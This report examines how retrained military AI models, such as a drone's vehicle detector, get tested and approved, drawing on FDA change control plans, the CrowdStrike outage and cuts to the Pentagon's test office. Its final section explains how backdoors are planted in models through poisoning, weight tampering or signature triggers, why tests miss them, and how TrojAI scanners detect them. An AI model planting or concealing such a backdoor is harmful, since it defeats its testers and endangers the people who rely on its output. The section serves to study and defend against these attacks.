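Israeli officers reportedly checked one sample of Lavender's output and then accepted its later lists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also approves future versions of some AI models before they are built, but it does so by approving a written procedure for changing and testing the model. The security company CrowdStrike also had a procedure, which included automated checks on its frequent updates, but on 19 July 2024 a faulty update passed those checks and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

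### Getting changes approved in advance

FDA evaluates a device as it stands at one point in time, and a maker who changes it significantly usually has to apply again. This is awkward for a model that developers retrain every few months. A 2022 law therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. If FDA authorizes both, the maker can release the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

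FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, and release it. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

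One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the decoy update. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The new version passes if it has significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity, the medical term for recall, stays within an agreed margin of the original's.

The FDA wants device makers to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up undetected. If each version only had to come within two points of its predecessor, ten updates could lose 20 points of recall without any of them failing.

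The developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. If a version misses a pass mark, the maker should record the failure and not release that version. But the maker may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable when a scanner was broken, but it lets the maker decide which failures count.

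The FDA doesn't review each version, so it controls later updates mainly through legal enforcement. A device whose maker departs from the plan is generally considered "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### Changes that still need a new application

Under FDA's guidance, a plan can't change what a device is for, and planned changes should be few, specific and testable. In the intensive care example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker can't offer this feature under the plan, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), changes outside the plan's scope still require a new submission.

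A separate 2024 FDA draft covering all medical devices also treats some changes as unsuitable for a plan. According to the FDA Group, a consultancy, these include fixes for safety problems, new patient populations and changes that may need new clinical data. The decoy update fixes a fault that crews found in combat, so a military version of that rule might exclude it.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that the provider defined at the first one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague definition would exempt almost any retraining.

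Few makers use these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Other counts are higher. The consultancy Innolitics found 30 among 295 devices cleared in 2025, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among 168 for 2024. Together, these counts give 58 for two years, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found for three.

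The records are part of the problem. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers the period to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. For nine of the 34, FDA's database did not match the device's summary. None of the public summaries specified how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining. Lugo and Davis found the same gap in the Pentagon's purchasing guidance.

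### A lung-scan model and its pass marks

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The research team includes employees of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

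Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly clears. The second version had to meet the same minimums as the first, and the plan also required evidence that neither measure had fallen by ten points or more.

| Measure | Minimum | First version | Second version | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
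| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so the new version passed. The test covered 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the new one was right about six more patients overall, so it must have been right on eight of the ten and wrong on two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11 percent of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the improvement as modest and not statistically significant, but the plan didn't require an improvement.

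A later version could lose a few points of sensitivity and still pass. Doctors can perhaps accept that loss in a tool that adds to other evidence before a possible biopsy. The overall score also does not show that both versions found only 11.8 percent of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good.

The developers tested both versions on the same 300 patients. They acknowledge this as a limitation, though reusing the test set once probably does little harm. They also kept the first version as a fallback for patients without a lung-capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300. An army could keep its old detector for conditions where the new one is untested. But software can easily detect a missing measurement, while it may not detect that a drone has flown into unfamiliar conditions.

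### A change control plan for the decoy update

A military plan for the vehicle detector could follow FDA's structure.

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining on new footage from the same cameras; new labels for decoys, which the drone never attacks |
| Protocol: data | Hidden footage from flights and places the developer hasn't used, including covered trucks, snow and civilian traffic |
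| Protocol: retraining | What triggers an update, which parts of the model may change, and which old examples stay in the training data |
| Protocol: testing | Fewer alerts on inflatables, with limits on lost recall and on false alarms for each class, compared with both the original and the latest version |
| Protocol: release | A few drones first, then more; conditions for returning to the older version |
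| Impact assessment | What happens if the detector learns to ignore loose fabric; how this update interacts with the last one; what crews need to know |

Adding mobile radars as targets, changing the camera or removing the operator would require a new approval. Directive 3000.09 leaves open when a retrained model "substantially" differs from the approved one, and the plan would settle this in advance. Officials would accept the scope and the pass marks once, much as they accept a security pipeline under continuous authorization.

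Approving updates in advance is harder for targeting models than for medical devices because an enemy deliberately changes its appearance to deceive the model. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an analysis of a plan to bring the FDA approach into EU device law, notes that that approach covers only changes that makers can anticipate when they apply. Officials could approve "retraining against new decoys" as a category, but nobody can collect test images of a decoy that the enemy hasn't built. Each new decoy therefore requires some human judgement, because someone has to choose new images and decide whether they represent the threat.

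Secrecy removes some outside checks. FDA recommends that makers tell users how an update changed performance and publish a summary of the plan, so researchers can count and criticise the plans. An army that published its detector's recall on covered trucks would help the enemy decide what to cover. Only people with clearance could examine the evidence, and most of them would work for the armed forces or their suppliers. The few images of new enemy equipment might also come from a single front, which would rule out testing on footage from elsewhere.

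Errors are also easier to find in medicine. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7 percent of the patients in the Fibresolve test, and a patient with a wrong diagnosis may return to a doctor who corrects it. Makers must report adverse events to FDA. Someone a drone has mistaken for a soldier usually can't report the mistake, and a truck the detector missed drives away. Even medical devices may not be followed up adequately. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has ordered FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after release.

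### How the CrowdStrike file passed its checks

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. One of CrowdStrike's two kinds of update was new program code, which included its machine-learning models. CrowdStrike tested this code automatically and manually, then released it to its own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could stay one or two versions behind.

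CrowdStrike classed content files, which describe new attack patterns to look for, as configuration data rather than code, and released them by a faster route with no such stages. A military pipeline could treat a detector's new weights the same way, although the faulty CrowdStrike file contained no AI model.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when the company released a new template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition had 21 fields, but the program that used it supplied only 20 values. Automated testing used a fixed set of 12 cases, with data that engineers had chosen by hand. In every case, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value.

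The template passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike released the first content file based on it that day and three more in April. All four had the wildcard in the last field, and they worked.

On 19 July the company released two further sets of patterns, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator compared that set with the template's definition, found the expected 21 fields, and passed it. On customers' machines, the software looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

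The validator worked as designed, but it relied on the same wrong definition as the file. The Stack, a technology news site, observed that CrowdStrike had depended on this validator instead of testing how the updates behaved on real machines. An automated test of a targeting model has the same weakness if the same mistaken labeller prepared both the training and test images.

### Four successes that tested nothing new

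CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons why the company released the file. The template had passed its tests in March, staff trusted the validator's checks, and the earlier files had worked.

Four successes are weak evidence even if each is a fair trial. By the formula used earlier for clean test runs, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 percent. Running each file on a huge number of computers only repeated the same few cases, though it may have felt like far more evidence. None of those cases used the 21st field, so there had been no trials of what mattered in July.

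A detector can build up the same kind of record. Twenty updates may pass the regression suite and fly all summer without a reported problem. But if the suite has no covered trucks and there was no snow on the ground, the twenty-first update is as untested on both as the first was. A long clean record may even make reviewers less careful, as the tested adviser made the West Point cadets less careful.

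### What stages would have changed

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A staged release first sends an update to a small group, often called a canary, and expands only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of those machines and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. If it had started with its own computers, as it already did for new code, its customers might not have been affected.

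Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but it didn't repair the others. CrowdStrike's driver loads early when Windows starts, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the correction. About 99 percent of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

By then the company had begun to close the gaps. CrowdStrike lists the changes in its analysis of 6 August.

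| Gap | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| No check that the definition matched the program | An automatic comparison whenever engineers build the software | 27 July |
| The program could read past the end of its list | A check on the length of the list | Added 25 July; release to all affected versions due by 9 August |
| Tests had only a wildcard in the last field | Tests with a specific pattern in every field of every template | By 6 August |
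| The validator assumed that the program supplied 21 values | Extra checks against the number of values supplied | Due by 19 August |
| No test of each new set of patterns | A test of every one before release | By 6 August |
| No staged release of content files | Release in stages, with a wait between them | By 6 August |

CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code and let customers decide when and where to install content files. None of the listed changes requires a person to sign off on each file, but a customer such as a hospital can now hold back an update that CrowdStrike considers ready. The military equivalent would be letting a brigade keep its old detector until another unit has tried the new one.

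### Why rollback can't undo a strike

Both precedents suggest that people can approve a procedure once instead of approving every version, but a gap in the procedure then affects every version that goes through it. Nobody can list all the gaps beforehand, so much of the protection has to come from releasing updates slowly and being able to withdraw them.

Releasing an update in stages works well for crashes because they are obvious, so the first few machines reveal the fault. Wrongful strikes are much harder to notice. In the earlier example, an update raises the share of strikes on the wrong object to 10 percent, the unit discovers one such mistake in ten, and it needs records of about 4,700 strikes to detect the change. A force that makes 200 strikes a day would reach that number in 24 days if every drone had the update. If only 5 percent of the drones had it, they would make ten strikes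 a day and take 470 days. A staged release would therefore delay the discovery without reducing the number of wrongful strikes before it.

No commander would wait 470 days. After a week, the first group would have made 70 strikes, about seven of them on the wrong object, and the unit would most likely have discovered no more than one of those mistakes. The update would appear to have a good record and would then go to everyone.

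Rollback affects only what the software does next. A crashed computer can work again after a repair. In medicine, a maker can sometimes correct past results too, and FDA asks whether it will rerun patients' earlier data on an updated model and tell them if the difference matters. An army could rerun its strike footage through the old detector and find strikes that the old version would not have proposed. That might help investigators and families, but it would not reverse the deaths. An army also can't send a correction to a drone whose link the enemy has jammed.

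For a targeting model, the first stages must therefore reveal errors before anyone fires. The army could install the new version on unarmed scout drones and keep its detections away from the artillery. Both versions could process the same footage, and people could examine every image where the two versions disagree. If the drone's processor is too small to run both, the comparison could be done on the ground afterwards. Suppose the new version misses a third of the covered trucks that the old one detects. If the drones film ten trucks that the old version detects, there is a 98 percent chance that the two versions disagree on at least one.

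This method can't reveal a decoy that fools both versions, or errors caused by snow if the scouts fly only in July. Someone still has to choose where the scouts fly and look at the images. The method also takes time, and the armed drones keep attacking inflatable launchers in the meantime, so the commander who most needs the update will have the strongest reason to skip the first stage.

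## The Pentagon's operational test office after the 2025 staff cuts

A commander who badly needs an update is a poor judge of whether to skip its trial stage. The US Congress had a similar worry about the officials who buy weapons, so in 1983 it created the operational test office (DOT&E), outside their control, to judge whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. In May 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. He didn't mention automation in the order, but the office's new director wants much more of it.

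### What the office can stop

The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The law makes the director and staff independent of every Pentagon official responsible for buying weapons, so testers can report that a gun doesn't work without relying on its programme manager for promotion.

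The armed services' test agencies run the tests. The office decides which programmes to oversee, approves their test plans, checks that the planned tests took place and evaluates the results, as the watchdog group POGO explains in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

Amy Henninger, now the director, described the office's powers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger* before her confirmation. A major programme can't move to full-rate production until the office has reported on it to Congress and the defence secretary, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. If officials want to go ahead despite poor results, the director can argue with them and then tell Congress, but Henninger's answers mention no power to overrule the officials.

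In the decoy example, the office can no longer even delay production by the time developers retrain the detector, because the army already has the drones. The office can still direct extra tests of some changes to weapons in service and report bad results. Those reports are probably its main source of influence, since programmes need money from Congress.

### What outside testers find

Public evidence that independent testing finds faults developers missed is mainly individual cases. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, write that it has repeatedly exposed critical flaws that others overlooked, but they give no count. They led the office before the cuts, so they know its record well, but they are also defending their old institution.

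One of POGO's cases is the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. An Air Force officer struggled for years to get the Army to approve firing real antitank weapons at a Bradley loaded with fuel and ammunition. A test on an empty vehicle can show whether a round gets through the armour, but not whether the ammunition inside then explodes. The Army could have reported the results of an empty-vehicle test honestly and still known little about what would happen to a crew. Similarly, a developer who tests a detector only on uncovered trucks can report the results honestly and still know little about how well it detects covered ones.

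In the more recent X-62A flights, pilots noticed overly aggressive flying that the simulated fights hadn't revealed. But those pilots worked closely with the developers, so the flights are better evidence for live testing by experienced people than for a separate testing office.

Even a full count of faults would be hard to interpret, because it would include both faults the developer overlooked and faults it knew about but left out of its reports. Better automated tests can help a developer find the faults it overlooked, but a developer that doesn't want to report a fault can leave the relevant test out of the suite.

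### The order of May 2025

The Department of Defense's order *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. It required that other civilian employees get notice and that contracts for outside staff end within seven days. The senior civilian leaders went on leave immediately. Carroll Quade, until then the Navy department's deputy for test and evaluation, became acting director.

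Hegseth said he ordered the cuts because an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Roger Wicker, the Armed Services Committee's chairman, supported the order at a July 2025 hearing, arguing that the office had become an "excessive bureaucratic obstacle" and that the order returned it to its original purpose (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Consider the Nominations of Mr. Michael T. Powers*, 2025).

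The office may also have lost staff partly for trying to do the job Congress gave it. Sources told Albon (2025), for *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, that the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project, had helped trigger the cuts.

The size of the cut depends on whether one counts staff or authorized civilian posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94 before the order, including 12 military personnel, so a limit of 45 was a 52 percent cut. Authorized civilian posts fell by 76 percent, although only 106 of the 126 were filled before the cut, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

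Some posts have since been restored. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists authorized civilian posts by area in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
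| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May figures add up to 89 instead of 126, perhaps because the table leaves out areas the office closed. One of the directorates the office eliminated had handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

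Cyber assessment has nearly all its posts back, but land warfare, which would presumably cover a drone that hunts vehicles, has only about a quarter. The Pentagon's software authorization rules also set much firmer requirements for a detector's security than for its ability to find trucks.

### Fewer programmes and busier testers

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Some of the 92 programmes that left the list had finished their tests, others had merged or ended, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight, so not all of them lost independent testing.

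The office dropped some programmes that were still very active. It no longer oversees operational testing of the XM7, the Army's new rifle, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025). It also dropped the aircraft meant to replace some of the Army's Black Hawk helicopters, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in another letter. The Army can still test both, but it would be evaluating its own purchases.

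The remaining staff have more to do, even though the office's list of programmes is shorter. The office had about two programmes for each authorized civilian post before the order and nearly four in January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Lack of expertise matters for AI because a bad test plan can look sound. For example, an officer who has spent a career on armour may not notice that half the hidden test images came from the same flights as the training data.

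The order also ended contractor support, which cut off the staff's access to test data for about two months because an outside research institute ran the database. The office also lost its deputy directors' senior rank, which had given them roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. A general may find it easier to ignore a critical report from a more junior official.

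GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops. It found no confirmed cases and credited the reorganization with streamlining some processes.

Programmes that use a fast purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition get particularly little oversight. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more. According to Military Times, the law doesn't explicitly put these programmes under the office, and the office's staff worry that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. A service might want to buy a cheap drone quickly, even if its detector changes every few weeks.

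### Congress and the missing reports

Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Section 904 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the test office's legal duties. In an August letter, Warren cites GAO's audit to argue that the Pentagon isn't meeting this requirement. Congress also asked for a report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, which the test office hadn't delivered by May 2026.

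DOT&E still published its main public document, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in March. It has more than 340 pages and covers weapons from rifles to aircraft carriers. Quade doesn't discuss the job losses in his introduction. He wants to reduce or even eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from all three. This would save time, but a smaller office would rely more on data from people who want the weapon to pass.

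The annual report also explains why simulation isn't enough on its own. Testers need simulations because they can't run live tests of every combat scenario, but they must keep comparing the predictions with physical tests. Surveys are often the only way to find out how tired or frustrated a system makes its operators. A regression test on stored images can't show whether a drone crew has stopped paying attention to alerts.

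By the end of July 2026, the office had removed all its annual reports from its public website. Members of Congress demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. According to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, the reason was the risk that other countries could use AI to find weaknesses in the weapons.

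The concern is fair, since a table of a detector's failures would help an enemy choose its camouflage. But the reports were already unclassified, and on 17 August POGO found that the files were still on the same website with only the links gone. POGO then posted links to them itself. The law still requires an unclassified annual report to Congress. The office's influence depends largely on its reports, so losing public readers weakens it.

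### Henninger's case for automation

Henninger has a doctorate in computer engineering, with a dissertation on AI, and used to advise the office on software and cybersecurity. At her hearing on 31 July 2025 she promised to press for "speed, automation and digital testing everywhere I possibly can", with caution where necessary. Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025) shortened this to "automation everywhere", but said she didn't want automation at the expense of live testing. The Senate confirmed her, and she took office on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*.

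She argues that a single test before purchase goes out of date because the software and the enemy's methods keep changing after a weapon enters service. Testers can work faster by, for example, joining a programme earlier, collecting data during training exercises and combining developmental with operational tests. She told the senators that the services treat these as emergency measures when they should be routine. Automation and digital models would then let testers speed up without simply adding people.

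In her written answers, she proposed giving routine tasks to software so that staff could focus on harder analysis. She said that testers who can't fully recreate a threat should use accredited simulations "anchored by live test events". She also wants to compare new systems with the ones they replace. She was discussing whole weapons, but applying the same principle to a retrained detector would require a regression test.

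Much of this is convincing. A program can run two detectors on thousands of images overnight, and an office with five posts for land warfare can't do that by hand every week. But her plan also requires staff who can independently evaluate the simulations and threat models. When Senator Angus King asked how she would do the job with 30 percent of the people, she said she hadn't been briefed on the order and would do her own analysis. She also pointed out that the services' agencies do the testing.

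A year later the office was still analysing its workforce and workload. Henninger may ask for more people once the analysis is finished.

### An automated evaluation system

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also asked companies for an "evaluation harness" for AI, under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, 2026).

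The system has to break a complex ability into smaller, measurable tasks, and then simulate stress and failing networks in a way that testers can repeat. It must also attack the models automatically, including with adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model misbehave. Peck (2026) adds in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that it must define a good score and favor no vendor's design. According to ExecutiveGov, it should handle newly released models and check whether people and AI do better together than either does alone.

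That last test could be very useful because it covers the reviewers as well as the model. The mention of prompts suggests that the buyers mainly have language models in mind. A vehicle detector would need different attacks, such as painted patterns or heated decoys, and someone would have to keep adding to them as the enemy invented new ones.

The requirement to treat vendors equally protects companies from one another, but it doesn't stop the customer from skewing the result. The Defense Innovation Unit has some interest in good scores because its job is to get commercial technology into use, and an official who can change the benchmark can make a weak model pass. The operational test office could run the same software with much less conflict of interest, but it would need the staff to do so.

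### Why Schmidt and Guertin want tools and testers

Schmidt and Guertin invested in automation as directors, and they suggest using AI to coordinate tests across many laboratories. GAO, which documented the harm from the cuts, also recommended in a December 2025 report repeated testing with digital twins, which are detailed software models of real systems. So the disagreement is mostly about whether these tools justify having fewer testers.

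Schmidt and Guertin's first objection is that if the Pentagon dismisses testers before the testing tools are reliable, it may end up with neither the testers nor reliable tools. Carmakers already do a great deal of testing by simulation, but testing a car is a more limited problem than testing a joint force whose opponent keeps adapting. Some military projects use automated tests successfully, but few have shown that these methods work for operational testing under changing battlefield conditions.

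They also insist that people extensively validate the testing tools, and that no "black-box algorithm" certify a weapon without human judgement. CrowdStrike's validator shows why this is necessary, since it correctly applied a wrong definition and staff trusted the result. An office that replaces people with tools is likely to lose the testers who understand a weapon well enough to find such a mistake.

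They also argue that skipping a test can slow a system's adoption, because commanders may hesitate to use a system whose limits nobody has established. This is plausible for a cautious commander, but the officers in the Lavender case reportedly adopted a system quickly after one sample check. Under enough pressure, people may use a weapon even without good reason to trust it.

In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), Schmidt, Guertin and Carnegie Mellon University's John Robert go further towards Henninger's position. They would count validated developmental evidence towards operational findings earlier, but they still want independent oversight and maintain that simulation can't fully replace live trials.

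### More models and few people to evaluate them

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) is mainly about generative AI. Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to remove many old barriers but hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading companies' new models within 30 days of release. In May, it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or equipment.

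The same strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements that no statute imposes. This could affect targeting models. A Pentagon manual requires testers to keep a dataset independent of the developer's, and a directive requires changed weapons to be retested. The board could presumably waive either requirement unless Congress writes it into law.

The Pentagon's AI office is also short of staff. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorized posts in February 2026, according to a GAO report of 14 October described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. A working council meant to coordinate the plan didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on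 generative AI, had taken priority.

This division carries out policy rather than judging weapons, so its seven empty posts are not tester vacancies. But programme offices depend on the Pentagon's AI office for guidance on testing models, and Lugo and Davis found that they could easily overlook it. With too few people to promote the guidance and too few testers to notice when it is ignored, a programme could test a detector like ordinary software without anyone objecting.

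### What nobody can measure yet

Hegseth removed most of the office's civilian staff by memo, within months and without needing automation. The law on the office's independence, which stayed the same, protects the director's right to report a bad result but gives less protection to the staff who would find one. Automation may matter more now as a reason not to rehire them.

The cuts also suggest that leaders can keep fielding weapons without this office's cooperation. A programme that leaves the oversight list no longer needs the office to approve its test plan. The services still need their own testers, who run the trials but work for the organizations that want the weapons.

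Nobody knows whether American weapons have become worse as a result. Suppose 40 of the 92 dropped programmes were still developing weapons, and the office would have found a serious fault in one in ten of them. Four weapons would then have unreported serious faults. They might not be used in combat for years, and when one failed, the armed forces could keep the failure secret or blame the crew. Four failures spread over a decade would be hard to distinguish from bad luck. Meanwhile, the number of documented faults could fall simply because fewer people were looking for them.

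Retrained detectors change every few weeks, so testing them could show sooner whether the Pentagon can manage with fewer testers. The Pentagon would have to employ an independent team of testers to take a random sample of updates that had passed their automated tests and fly each one over decoys, covered trucks and civilian traffic. If the team rarely found anything the automated tests had missed, that would be evidence that fewer testers are enough.

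## Hidden behaviour in the model or in the AI that tests it

Test flights over decoys and covered trucks can reveal what a retrained detector has lost by accident, but they are a poor defence against deliberate tampering. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a secret trigger is present. A backdoored detector could find launchers and trucks as well as a clean one but miss every vehicle with a certain marking.

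Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, changing the weights or altering the network's design, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. In an early demonstration, an image classifier did well on its test data but misread a stop sign with a simple mark on it.

### Why the trigger is never in the tests

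An attacker will choose a trigger that appears in none of the stored test images, and adding more images barely helps. If the trigger appears by chance in one battlefield image in ten million, a random test set of 100,000 images has about a 1 percent chance of including it. Even if the set did include it, the trigger would cause a single error, which nobody would notice among the 5,000 errors that a detector with 95 percent accuracy would make.

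Comparing the old and new versions image by image doesn't help detect a backdoor either. If someone plants the backdoor during the decoy update, the new version can behave like a clean one on every stored image. If the old version already had the backdoor, the new one may have it too, because backdoors in image classifiers can survive when developers adapt the model to a new task. Hiding the test images from the developer doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker only has to know the trigger.

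### What the 2022 theorem proves

In some settings, no practical amount of testing can reveal a backdoor, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank checks the model on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

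What they proved depends on how much the tester can see.

| | Testers who can only query the model | Testers who can inspect the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices or hidden statistical patterns are hard |
| Guarantee for the attacker | No efficient tester can find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ | No efficient tester can tell a backdoored network from a clean one |
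| What the attacker tampers with | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| After someone sees a triggered input | They still can't make new ones | They can trigger the backdoor on any input |

"Efficient" means the tester's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of modern cryptography assumes they do.

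The version for testers who can only query the model relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model answers exactly as it did before unless an input contains a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to see a difference. A tester who could read the weights might notice the signature check, which the researchers didn't try to hide, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour.

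Modern vehicle detectors have many layers, and developers train them through repeated small corrections to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether anyone can hide a backdoor in such a network from a tester with full access. An inspector with full access to the drone's detector might therefore find a backdoor, but is not guaranteed to.

The camera also makes the attacker's job harder. A loan applicant can type an exact figure, but a drone films a truck from changing angles, in changing light and through dust. A signature can be made to tolerate some distortion, but a trigger that has to work through a moving camera probably needs to be larger and cruder than one typed into a form, which would make it easier to find.

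An attacker who uses only false labels also can't teach a model a trigger that is too hard for a defender to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, to train a model that reacts to the trigger. A defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind, who knows which ones contain the trigger, can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognizes it. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't learn to recognize.

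This is some comfort to an army worried about a bribed labeller. But to defend itself the army needs examples of triggered images, and those may not exist until enemy trucks have driven past the drones. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who control the weights or the random numbers, so the army probably has more to fear from the people who run its training than from those who label its images.

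### Scanning a model for backdoors

TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years studying how to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. Its testers trained large sets of clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted programs that scored how likely each model was to contain a backdoor, and the testers ran these programs on models the teams had never seen.

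The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis searches the model's weights for statistical oddities and works best on small models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers, searching for a small patch that makes the model confuse one label with another, such as labelling launchers as buses, and repeating the search for other pairs of labels. If a small patch works on nearly every image, the model may well have a backdoor.

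The usual score for such a program is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect program scores 1. These are the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion.

| Models scanned | Best score |
|---|---|
| Object detectors, two designs and one dataset (2022) | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, more varied designs and datasets (2023) | 0.93 |
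| Image classifiers, five rounds (2020–2022) | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Classifiers of network traffic (2024) | 0.71 |
| Large language models (2024) | 1.00 |

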